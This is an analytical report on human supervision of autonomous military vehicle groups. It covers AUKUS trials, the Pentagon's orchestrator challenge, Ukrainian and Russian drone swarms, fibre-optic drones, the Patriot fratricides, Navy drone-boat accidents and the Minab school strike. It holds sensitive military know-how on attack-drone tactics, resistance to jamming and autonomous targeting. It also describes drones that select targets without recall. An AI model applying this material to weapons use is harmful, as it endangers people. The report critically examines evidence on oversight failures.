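The OFFSET exercises simulated even electronic warfare, using Bluetooth transmitters in place of the actual equipment. Vehicles faced real electronic attacks in a 2023 trial in South Australia called TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments), which was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The trial ran from 4 September to 5 October, according to Savage (2024), and one of the vehicles was the Viking, a six-wheeled British robot that can carry 750 kilograms.

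In an AUKUS trial, unarmed British and American ground robots played the part of missile launchers and their supporting vehicles. Australian scientists attacked them electronically, interfered with their optical sensors and disrupted their navigation and timing signals, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* adds that the attacks included lasers and that the robots carried out many missions, such as scouting a route.

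The Australian Department of Defence (2024) said the trial tested whether the vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to one another. The British and American accounts do not report how many missions succeeded, how long the vehicles took to recover or how many people supervised them. The governments have good reason for secrecy, since a list of the attacks that worked would be useful to an enemy. But their description of the trial as a success shows only that it took place and that the organisers learned from it.

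The published evidence therefore lacks measurements of operators controlling large groups under real electronic attack. OFFSET measured operators with large groups but did not include real attacks, and TORVICE, which did, has no public measurements. A group the size of OFFSET's could do much worse under the attacks used in TORVICE, because each lost link adds to the vehicles the operator has to account for.

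Other AUKUS trials have focused on making the three countries' systems work together. In April 2023, at Upavon in England, the partners exchanged AI models between their drones and retrained them in flight, which the Australian Department of Defence (2023) called a world first. Retraining in flight could help in a contested setting, where an enemy may change how its vehicles look and drones must quickly learn to recognise them. In a 2024 trial, drones from all three countries shared airspace while an AI team updated their software, according to the UK government. In Exercise Talisman Sabre in 2025, the partners used aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels to detect and delay an amphibious landing, with simulated strikes.

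In the most recent of these trials, on Salisbury Plain in England in June 2026, the AUKUS partners moved from two drones to six, according to *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The group was much smaller than Northrop Grumman's 174 vehicles, but the tasks were harder in some ways. The drones had to pick out targets among woodland instead of reading printed tags, and soldiers programmed them (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). Engineers worked beside the soldiers, so the trial does not show how a unit would manage without them.

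### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon is now paying companies to develop software that could direct mixed groups of vehicles from many manufacturers. In January 2026, it launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, a competition with up to $100 million in awards. The software must turn an operator's speech, text or touch into instructions for the vehicles. Companies compete in a series of increasingly difficult sprints and are eliminated if they fail one, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026).

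On 19 November 2026, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced but said it would publish the results only when the challenge was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). An official said in the announcement that the new capabilities reduce operators' workload, but this is a sponsor's claim with no figures to support it. The results may mainly describe the companies that survived every sprint, but an army would also need to know how often the other companies' software failed, and why.

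Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who heads one of the organisations behind the challenge, wants operators to state the effects, limits and priorities they want instead of "clicking through menus". This could save a lot of work, judging by OFFSET, whose operators found it slow to select vehicles from menus and to place points on a map within about half a metre of a target. A spoken command such as "search the houses north of the church" would be much quicker if the software understood it correctly. But the operators also had to talk to their teammates throughout a mission, and they couldn't speak to the software and a colleague at the same time.

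Donovan also wants the operator always to understand clearly what the system is doing and why. This may be harder, because OFFSET's operators were often busiest when trying to find out what had happened to their vehicles. A language model could answer a question such as "Which aircraft have not come back, and why?" in a sentence, but only if the vehicles' reports were getting through. When the Raytheon team's position reports fell half a minute behind, the dispatcher had no better information than the operator about where the vehicles were.

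## Combat use of group-controlled drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian crews direct groups of drones while Russian forces jam them and shoot them down. The crews face the real opposition that the OFFSET exercises lacked, but the war does not provide measurements like OFFSET's. Most public information comes from a government at war, soldiers who talk to reporters, and companies that sell software, all of whom have reasons not to disclose failures.

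### Group control in November 2026

On 6 November 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a technology for controlling several drones at once, which it is expanding together with Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation cluster. Units already use it to carry cargo at the front. According to Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), a mission works like this:

1. The operator marks an area on a map.
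2. Software plans routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide.
3. The drones take off one after another and fly there without satellite navigation.
4. The operator switches between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

The staggered take-off matters because the operator can steer only one drone at a time. Suppose each flight takes 20 minutes and the last three minutes need manual control. If five drones arrived together, the fifth would wait 12 minutes, whereas none would wait if they took off three minutes apart. The operator would steer for 15 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for a pilot who flew all five by hand. A strong headwind or a blocked route could still make drones arrive too close together, so that some would have to wait.

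Flying without satellite navigation protects the drones from jamming and spoofing of satellite signals, but the ministry overstates this when it calls them "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. The ministry also credits secure communications with keeping the drones on course, and the operator needs a link to steer them in the last minutes, so an enemy who broke that link could still disrupt the delivery. The ministry does not explain what a drone does if it loses contact at that stage. It also does not say whether the drones share information or take over each other's tasks, so the group may not be a swarm.

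The 108th Separate Assault Battalion, known as the Da Vinci Wolves, was one of the first units to use the technology systematically for deliveries. The ministry says the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month. It does not give the earlier number of deliveries, the battalion's drone losses, the weather conditions, the crew size or the number of drones that flew together. *Ціла група дронів одночасно* ("A whole group of drones at once"), published the same day by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, repeats the claim without an independent check.

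Any of the missing facts could change what the doubling means. If the battalion went from 100 deliveries with five drones lost to 200 deliveries with 40 lost, its loss rate would have risen from one drone per 20 deliveries to one per five. A month of clear skies after a month of storms could also double deliveries without new software. The claim is still plausible, because the software frees most of a pilot's time.

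Ukraine needs that time because it is short of soldiers. Front-line units often have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front (Livingstone, 2026, *‘We don’t have infantry’*). Another unit, Lasar's Group, saves manpower by assigning a whole raid of five bombers to one pilot (Mukhina, 2026, *One pilot, five bombers*). Pilots in NASA's simulation said they could comfortably manage about three aircraft at most, but they had no software like this to fly the routes.

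Relying on one pilot also creates a weak point, because the enemy can stop five bombers by hitting one person or one antenna. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, describes a Russian drone unit called Rubicon that hunts the equipment supporting Ukraine's drone operations, including antennas.

### The first routine swarm attacks

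In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on Ukraine's use of drone swarms, which analysts called the first known routine use of swarm technology in combat (Alistair MacDonald, republished by To Vima). Ukraine had been using coordinated groups of drones for more than a year by then. Israeli officials told local media in 2021 that their forces had used a swarm of small drones against militants in Gaza, but the Israeli military does not appear to have discussed swarms since.

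The Ukrainian attacks used software from a company called Swarmer. Units first used it to lay mines and later to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. A Ukrainian officer said he typically used three drones, while other units had used up to eight. The company had tested the software with 25 drones.

In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers attack a trench. The operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage once they spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide among themselves which bomber attacks and when. They can also adapt if a battery runs out.

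A planner, a drone operator and a navigator run such a mission. The officer said it would take nine people without the software. The usual group has three drones, so there is still one person per drone. Northrop Grumman's team at OFFSET had about 13 vehicles per person, but it was not under fire.

It is less clear who chooses the target. "You set the target and the drones do the rest," said Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, and the company said that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. The operator could give the command to engage after seeing the trench on video, in which case a person has checked the target, or could give it in advance for a whole zone, leaving software to determine whether what it finds is an enemy position.

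Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe the first arrangement, in which the operator studies what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision. They write as developers of such systems and give no figures for how long the operator has to decide or how often operators refuse. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether operators really check the targets or approve them out of habit.

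Fink and Westlake are more cautious about the information that goes into a mission. They warn that once communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct bad intelligence, and autonomy can speed up the consequences. Ukrainian units have set their own thresholds for how reliable information must be, but many of these apply only to one unit, system or type of mission. The sergeant in the valley may therefore have to decide about the farm trailers before the drones pass the bend.

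Early on, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network, the officer said. Short links between neighbouring drones are harder for an enemy to disrupt than a long link to the operator, but that advantage disappears if the drones overload those links. The software also makes each drone more expensive, which matters to an army that loses so many.

### Swarmer's 100,000 missions

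Swarmer says its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. This is the largest published figure for coordinated drones in combat, but it is the company's own, and Swarmer does not say how many of the missions used several coordinated drones.

The officer's account suggests that many did not. His unit had used the technology "more than a hundred times" by September 2025. A month later, the company's count was over 82,000, according to DroneXL (2026). Even at 200 missions each, it would have taken about 400 units to reach that total. Some units may have flown far more than his. But Swarmer mainly licenses its software to drone manufacturers, so the count could also include flights in which the software helped a single drone navigate.

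The published mission count has also stopped rising. Swarmer reported "more than 100,000" in a press release in February 2026, and Fink and Westlake used the same figure at the end of September. At the average rate up to October 2025, about 4,500 missions a month, the total would have passed 130,000 by then. The company may have kept using a convenient round number, or demand for its software may have fallen.

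Swarmer had a commercial reason to present its combat record favorably, because its mission count appeared in the prospectus for its share sale. DroneXL reports that the company's revenue in 2024 was only $329,410. The count is probably not made up, since inventing figures in a prospectus risks legal trouble, but it is unclear what Swarmer counts as a mission. A useful breakdown would give the number of drones on each mission, how many returned or reached their targets, and how often a person had to take over.

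### Mass launches that are not swarms

Journalists and officials often call any large drone attack a swarm, whether or not the drones work together. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Ukrainian commentary by Artem Veselov, objects to this usage. LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026) ("From wedding drone to swarm") also stresses cooperation over numbers.

Veselov places the synchronised attack between a swarm and a salvo of drones on preloaded routes. In a synchronised attack, the drones do not communicate with each other but follow plans that were coordinated before launch. People on the ground may be unable to tell such an attack from a swarm, which helps to explain why the word "swarm" is used loosely.

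Russia's raids with Shahed-type drones, which fly into their targets and explode, are mostly salvos. Russia builds thousands of these drones a month and mixes them with decoys to overload Ukrainian air defences. Veselov finds no public evidence that hundreds of Shaheds divide targets among themselves or reorganise an attack in flight. Some decoys may relay communications, which could be a step towards a swarm.

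In Operation Spiderweb, its best-known drone attack, Ukraine attacked bomber bases on 1 June 2025 with 117 first-person-view drones it had hidden deep inside Russia. The operation took 18 months to plan and succeeded because of deception, logistics and timing, not because the drones coordinated with one another as a swarm.

Veselov concludes that Russia uses drones in large numbers without coordinating them, while Ukraine coordinates drones but not in large numbers. He is a Ukrainian writer, but his assessment of Ukraine is more credible because it does not flatter his own side.

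The distinction also affects defence, because jamming the links between drones may break up a swarm but does nothing against a salvo, which has no such links. An army that mistakes one for the other could buy the wrong equipment.

### The fibre-optic alternative

A simpler way to avoid jamming is to control the drone through a cable. The drone unwinds a spool of optical fibre in flight, and the fibre carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, replacing the radio link. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* describes disruption of the control link as negligible and the risk of interception as virtually nonexistent. Because the drone sends no radio signals for control, detectors that search for them have trouble finding it.

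A cable keeps the link between pilot and drone working, so the drone does not need autonomy to cope with a lost link. The pilot also gets a clear picture until the last second and does not need software to recognise the target. But the pilot has to steer throughout the flight, so neglect time in the fan-out formula is close to zero and one pilot can handle only one drone.

| | Ordinary radio drone | Fibre-optic drone | Group using Swarmer's software |
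|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per drone, without explosives | About $400 in 2025 | About $800 in 2025 | Higher than without the software; no figure published |
| Range | Limited by battery and radio link | Usually 15–25 km, with some reaching 50 km | Depends on the drones |
| Pilots | One per drone | One per drone | One for a typical group of three, in a crew of three |
| Effect of jamming | Can cut off the pilot | Does not affect the cable | Drones can continue, but the operator may lose the chance to stop them |

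*‘They cannot be jammed’*, a press article archived by News Sniffer, gives prices from a Ukrainian drone workshop. At those prices, excluding explosives and the pilot's time, a radio drone is the cheaper way to hit a target only if it gets through more than half as often as a cabled one. Under heavy jamming, it may not get through that often.

The ranges come from Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), which also describes the drawbacks. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and a badly wound fibre can ruin it. One crew commander said that his unit's vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to bring up drones that turned out to be defective. One manufacturer's ground stations often do not work with another's drones, so units have to run several control systems. This would make it hard to coordinate cabled drones through software on the ground, although the cable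 itself does not prevent it.

Fibre-optic drones have nevertheless spread quickly. They make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). In January 2026, an official told Ukrainska Pravda that they made up no more than 15% of all drones along the front. The two figures, eight months apart, can't be read as a trend, because the National Guard is only part of Ukraine's forces and the share varied sharply between units. They do suggest that many units short of people still prefer a drone that needs a pilot's full attention.

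Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km*, reports that a Chinese company offers 100-kilometre reels of optical fibre in Russia, though this does not prove that anyone uses them in combat. UNITED24 Media notes that a longer cable needs a bigger reel, which makes the drone heavier. Russia and Ukraine both depend on China for the fibre, and 404 Media quotes an analyst who says that a Starlink satellite antenna now costs less than the longest-range spools.

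Ukraine has therefore put Starlink on more of its attack drones because it is impractical for Russia to jam, but this creates a new dependence on Starlink itself. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a Ukrainian drone brigade, said in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* that many strike crews could at some point lose their effectiveness without a replacement for Starlink. He also said that AI will increasingly have to process battlefield information that people cannot analyse alone. His opinion supports the data premise but is not a measurement.

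An enemy can also attack the cable directly. Chapple reported in *«Розумний колючий дріт»* ("Smart barbed wire") that Ukraine now uses a fence-like device that catches and cuts the fibres. A drone that loses its cable is in the same position as one that has lost its radio link, unless it has software to fall back on.

Crews can also combine the two approaches. Ukrainian crews have sent cabled drones first to destroy jammers so that cheaper radio drones could follow. The sergeant could let five drones search the road under a play and fly a sixth by cable to inspect the trailers. A person with a good picture would then make the hardest judgment, but the other five drones would have almost no supervision in the meantime.

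### Russian drones that fly without an operator

Russia has gone further in removing the operator, according to CSIS. Its V2U drone carries up to three kilograms of explosive over 40 to 60 kilometres and uses an onboard computer to search for targets. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they examined in June and July 2025, but found no modem or other external communication system in those from October and November. A drone without a communication link has no control signal for an enemy to jam, but its operators cannot recall it or work with it as a human-machine team after launch.

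CSIS reports that six or seven V2Us can fly in formation. If air defences hit one, the others scatter and regroup. The drones may recognise one another by markings on their wings, although CSIS inferred this from pictures and cannot confirm it. Coordination by sight would need no radio, but darkness, fog or smoke could presumably disrupt it.

CSIS says that in May 2025 seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a crowd of vehicles and civilians, formed a circle and then attacked. It takes this as evidence that the group chose its targets and made decisions together. But V2Us from the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have been able to redirect the group in May. Seven drones with the same software could also react to the same vehicles in the same way without coordinating. Either way, the incident is a warning about software that looks for vehicles and human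 activity by shape, contrast and movement, because it might react to the trailers in the valley without detecting that a family was inside.

Other Russian plans have produced less. Since 2021, the company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms in which an operator picks targets and software divides the work among the drones. In one design, a large drone would manage up to ten small ones. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone had used the system in combat, and the Ukrainian soldiers it spoke to could not confirm any use. Russia is willing to send half-finished systems to the front, so the lack of confirmed use is fairly good evidence that this one does not work yet.

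Russia has had more success with a modest form of autonomy in the Molniya, a cheap drone made of foam and plywood. The operator locks on to a target, and software tracks it by its contrast and movement. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone continues the attack. CSIS argued in April 2026 that this makes the Molniya about as resistant to jamming as a drone controlled by cable, without the cable's weight. A basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first, and the improved Molniya-2 can fly up to 80 kilometres.

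Russian forces do not seem to regard the software as a full substitute for fibre-optic cables. On 19 November, an adviser to Ukraine's president said that Russian forces had begun to use more Molniyas with these cables, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026). One likely reason is that the software helps only after the operator has found a target, while a cable also protects against jamming during the search.

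CSIS is independent of both governments, but its evidence on the V2U comes largely from Ukrainian specialists, who had the wreckage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that Ukraine usually introduces new technology first, while Russia copies it effectively and spreads it through the army. It also finds disputes within both armies over which commander controls which depth of the battlefield and how independent drone units should work with commanders on the ground. Better software will not settle these disputes, and a drone group that divides its search area perfectly among its members can still search the wrong area because two headquarters disagree.

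### What combat reports can and cannot show

Combat is the only test in which an opponent keeps looking for ways to make the team fail. If crews go on using a system for months in those conditions, it must have some value to them. Their spending is also evidence, and is more convincing than praise in a press release. Ukrainian units buy some fibre-optic drones from their own budgets, and soldiers sometimes pay for them personally.

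The evidence also dates quickly, so a success rate measured in spring may be a poor guide to autumn. Russia's large-scale use of fibre-optic drones in 2024 surprised Ukraine, which then built up its own supply and by autumn 2026 was putting up devices to cut the cables. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged that the battlefield AI revolution was "not here yet", and within months the public learned of Swarmer's attacks and the V2Us without modems.

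Combat reports do not allow a fair comparison between drone groups and individually piloted drones, because commanders choose when to use each. Suppose a unit sends out groups on quiet nights, when 80% of missions succeed, and individually piloted drones under heavy jamming, when 50% do. The groups would look better even if they would have done worse under the same jamming. Failed missions are also rarely reported in the news.

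Readers can still test some claims against other records. The maker of the Knyaz Vandal, a Russian fibre-optic drone, claims that Russia produces as many as 50,000 a month. 404 Media reports that exports of fibre-optic cable to Russia peaked at 717.5 million metres in November 2025, after Ukraine had destroyed Russia's only fibre factory. Even if all of that cable had gone into this model, each drone would have had about 14 kilometres, while the advertised range is up to 40. The claim therefore looks too high, unless Russia used short spools, drew on stocks or imported ready-wound spools that the export figures leave out.

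Admissions that hurt the speaker's own side also deserve more weight, because the speaker has no obvious reason to invent them. Ukraine's commander-in-chief said in January 2026 that his forces were only "catching up" in fibre-optic drones, and the officer who praised Swarmer's software also described how it overloaded the network.

Ukraine could produce much better evidence without risking extra lives. It cannot equip every battalion with multi-drone control at once, so some will have to wait. If the ministry chose the order by lottery among battalions with similar needs, it could compare deliveries per crew and per lost drone between battalions with and without the software. It could keep the results secret until they would no longer help Russia.

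## Accident investigations and failed supervision

Accident investigations are a useful source on failures because combat reports leave many of them out. Investigators can examine wreckage and recordings, question the crew and establish what was on their screens. Investigations also cover failures too rare to appear in most experiments. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in a campaign of about 41,000 coalition flights. An experiment with 1,000 flights under the same conditions would have had only about a 5% chance of producing such a mistake.

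But investigations cover only operations that went wrong. If an inquiry blames a crew for trusting its software too much, readers also need to know how often other crews trusted it just as much and were right. Unusually, Patriot also has figures on successes.

### Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based automated weapon, not a team of vehicles. Its software classifies what its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if the crew approves (human in the loop), while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew stops it (human on the loop).

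Before dawn on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), as the aircraft started to descend, its flight path began to match Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

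The Patriot crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. The battery sent out an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile hit a friendly Tornado aircraft, killing both people aboard.

The Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of air traffic. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.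 If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the software stayed in automatic mode. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Radio interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But in automatic mode the software needed only a ready launcher, and the first one available fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

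An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it found that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and called the finding hindsight bias. He doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18.

### Why authority to hold fire did not help

In both cases, people had the authority to prevent the launch but lacked other things that the NATO working group considered necessary for meaningful control. Those who fired on the Tornado had little time and little understanding of the situation. The officer at headquarters could not predict what the order would do, because he or she either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it under pressure.

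The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol but not the evidence behind it. Their only other check was the IFF signal, and its failure seemed to confirm the mistake, because a friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment, like an enemy missile, sends no reply.

The crew also had no training in how unlikely a real missile was. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles amid the 41,000 friendly flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would have reported about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost half of its alarms would have been wrong. When attacks on drones are rare, many of the alarms about them will likewise be false, even if the software seldom makes mistakes.

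The board called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success", judging eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. By Hawley's count, two of eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft. That failure rate of nearly one in five engagements should matter more to a crew about to fire than the rate per flight, about one in 20,000, which a pilot would care more about.

The board found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

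Hawley traces the shootdowns to decisions made long before the war. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting a friendly aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use this mode. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 changed the Army's attitude toward the mode. The Army then reduced crews' training and experience, although Hawley had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on automatic mode.

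Hawley is describing his own vindication, so his account calls for some caution, but the Defense Science Board made similar criticisms of the crews' training and of the largely automatic way they operated. *Machine Failing* (2024), which studies how flawed software development contributes to military accidents, also includes the Patriot shootdowns among its cases. The Ministry of Defence, however, describes the crew as launching the missile at the Tornado, while Hawley blames reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. If the crew did approve the launch, a system with a human in the loop failed for much the same reasons as one with a human on the loop.

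After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request approval, so in Hawley's view this effectively removed Patriot from the war. There were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The Army later added checks before launch and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred when tests did not follow the script.

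### What carries over to groups of vehicles

The sergeant mostly does not face the Patriot crew's extreme time pressure. The crew believed a missile was about to hit them, whereas the sergeant's drones have nobody aboard and can usually back away from the trailers, and losing a drone is better than killing a family. The sergeant would face something closer to the crew's choice only if the convoy were already under attack.

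The F/A-18 case applies more directly, because a vehicle's response to a command can also depend on its mode. "Resume" might send one drone back to searching and another, left in attack mode, towards a target. The display should therefore show what each vehicle will do if the sergeant sends the command. Silence from a drone, like a missing IFF reply, can have a harmless explanation. The Patriot crew was short of information even with its own radar on site, while the sergeant depends on radio links for everything beyond the bend.

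### Drone boats in California in 2025

In 2025, the US Navy had several failures with small unmanned boats off California. Officials have published little about them, so most details come from journalists and their unnamed sources.

In May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically went idle. Personnel worked through the night, until 9 a.m., to tow them to shore, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The boats used Lattice, software made by the American company Anduril. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but four sailors raised warnings in a follow-up report, which said that company representatives had misguided the military.

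Anduril defended its testing record in general terms. A spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents it had documented involving Anduril aircraft were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. The company said that failures were an intentional part of testing and published a blog post about problems with both Lattice and its aircraft.

On 23 June, a drone boat capsized the support boat that was towing it out of a harbour. Katrina Manson describes this in her book *Project Maven*, in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The drone's autonomy mode was supposed to stay off until the drone was well out to sea, but it came on during the tow. The software then tried to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible on a tow rope. The drone sped up, slowed down and swerved until the support boat overturned and threw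 its captain into the water.

The captain could not take control of the drone, which then turned back and advanced at speed. Another captain steered a boat between them, and a third boat pulled the first captain out. The incident took about three minutes, and the first captain escaped without serious injury.

The Navy's preliminary explanation was that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command. Manson reports that a safety investigation later blamed an operator on the dock for accidentally sending a message that disabled the safety lock. A source told Reuters that software failures had also contributed, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software.

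These explanations are compatible, since a slip of the finger may have started the incident, but the design let one mistaken message unlock a boat under tow. L3Harris, which made the autonomy software, said that the operator did not work for the company and that its software had shown it could control equipment from different manufacturers. Neither point explains why the software could start the boat while it was still attached to another. Afterwards, boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a clear display of their current mode.

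In July, a drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit its right side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Video of the crash shows the stalled boat adrift and the other approaching at high speed, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025).

One boat came from the American company Saronic and the other from its rival BlackSea. Both companies and the Navy declined to comment. The Pentagon then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, Reuters reported, but did not say whether the company's software had caused the accidents. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The reporting does not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the other. Anyone designing a swarm would need to know whether it failed to detect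 the stalled boat, for example, or detected it and wrongly expected it to move.

In June 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, released an unclassified version of a 2025 report on the Navy's robotic and autonomous systems. *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the auditors called for a better development process. The auditors reviewed how the Navy manages these systems and were not investigating an accident.

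### How one fault can stop many vehicles

The boats in May probably stopped because of something they had in common, though the published account does not identify the fault. Identical software makes a fleet cheaper and easier to maintain, but any defect in it will be present in every vehicle.

Average reliability does not reveal this danger. Suppose that each of 30 boats has a 2% chance of stalling at launch, and that the Navy has two towboats on hand. The two columns below have the same average of 0.6 stalled boats per launch:

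| | Boats fail independently | All boats share one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Launches that two towboats can handle | About 98% | 98% |
| Boats to tow in the other 2% | Usually three | 30 |

A few small tests would probably not reveal the difference, and neither would the fan-out formula.

A fault response that is safe for one vehicle can be dangerous when many vehicles do it at once. Going idle is often sensible for a single boat that cannot carry out its instructions, but in the May exercise it left a group of boats drifting where they could get in the way of others. The July collision shows how much harm even one stalled boat can do. Similarly, if all six of the sergeant's drones returned to the same launch point after a fault, they could collide or run out of battery while waiting to land.

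An opponent who discovered a shared weakness could use it against every vehicle at once. An army can reduce this risk by updating a few vehicles before the rest, or by using different software on part of the group. But mixing software creates more connections that can fail, and Reuters' source blamed that kind of connection for the accidents in June and July. Software from several makers would therefore protect the team only if somebody had tested the programs together.

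Patriot batteries may also have shared a fault. The inquiry described their broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles as "generic", which suggests the criteria were standard. If so, other batteries could have made the same mistake, and adding batteries would have created more opportunities for the error without providing a way to catch it.

### An unattended boat on Lake Erie

The most detailed official findings of 2026 on an unmanned vessel concern a civilian one. On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat on Lake Erie hit an unmanned research vessel less than 16 feet long that belonged to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). One person suffered a minor injury. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, released its findings on 27 October 2026, according to *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*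 (Schuler, 2026).

The research vessel was holding its position by itself, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet. It could not detect traffic and steer out of the way, and it effectively had no lookout. A pilot on shore was monitoring it, but the NTSB called this monitoring passive and insufficient for the conditions.

The uncrewed vessel was also very hard to see, with only about a foot of its hull above the water, and it had no way to sound a warning. The motorboat's pilot never saw it. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*, adds that the motorboat's radar mast was folded down and that its pilot was not watching an electronic chart or monitoring the radio.

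No enemy was involved in this case, and the report describes only one research vessel and its remote pilot, so having too many vehicles does not seem to explain the failure. Supervision failed because the pilot left the vessel to software that could do only part of the job. The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location. By that standard, one boat that cannot avoid traffic may need more attention in a busy harbour than ten boats that can in empty water.

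### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed at least 123 children. The case involves Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the American company Palantir, rather than a team of unmanned vehicles, but it is relevant to human review at high tempo. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reported that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, so this does not show how long anyone spent on the school. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian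 School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Lawmakers demanded the review's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November. Without them, the strike shows only that human review failed to stop the mistake, and the software's role remains in dispute.

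### Four questions about each failure

| Case | What did the person know? | How much time was there? | Did intervention work? | Who could have stopped it earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | About a minute | The crew did not hold fire | Those who set the criteria, flight routes and training |
| F/A-18 | A false track; the officer overlooked the mode | Very little | The order to prepare caused the launch | Commanders who left the software in automatic mode |
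| Idle boats, May 2025 | The boats were rejecting inputs | Hours | Only by towing | Probably the developers and test planners |
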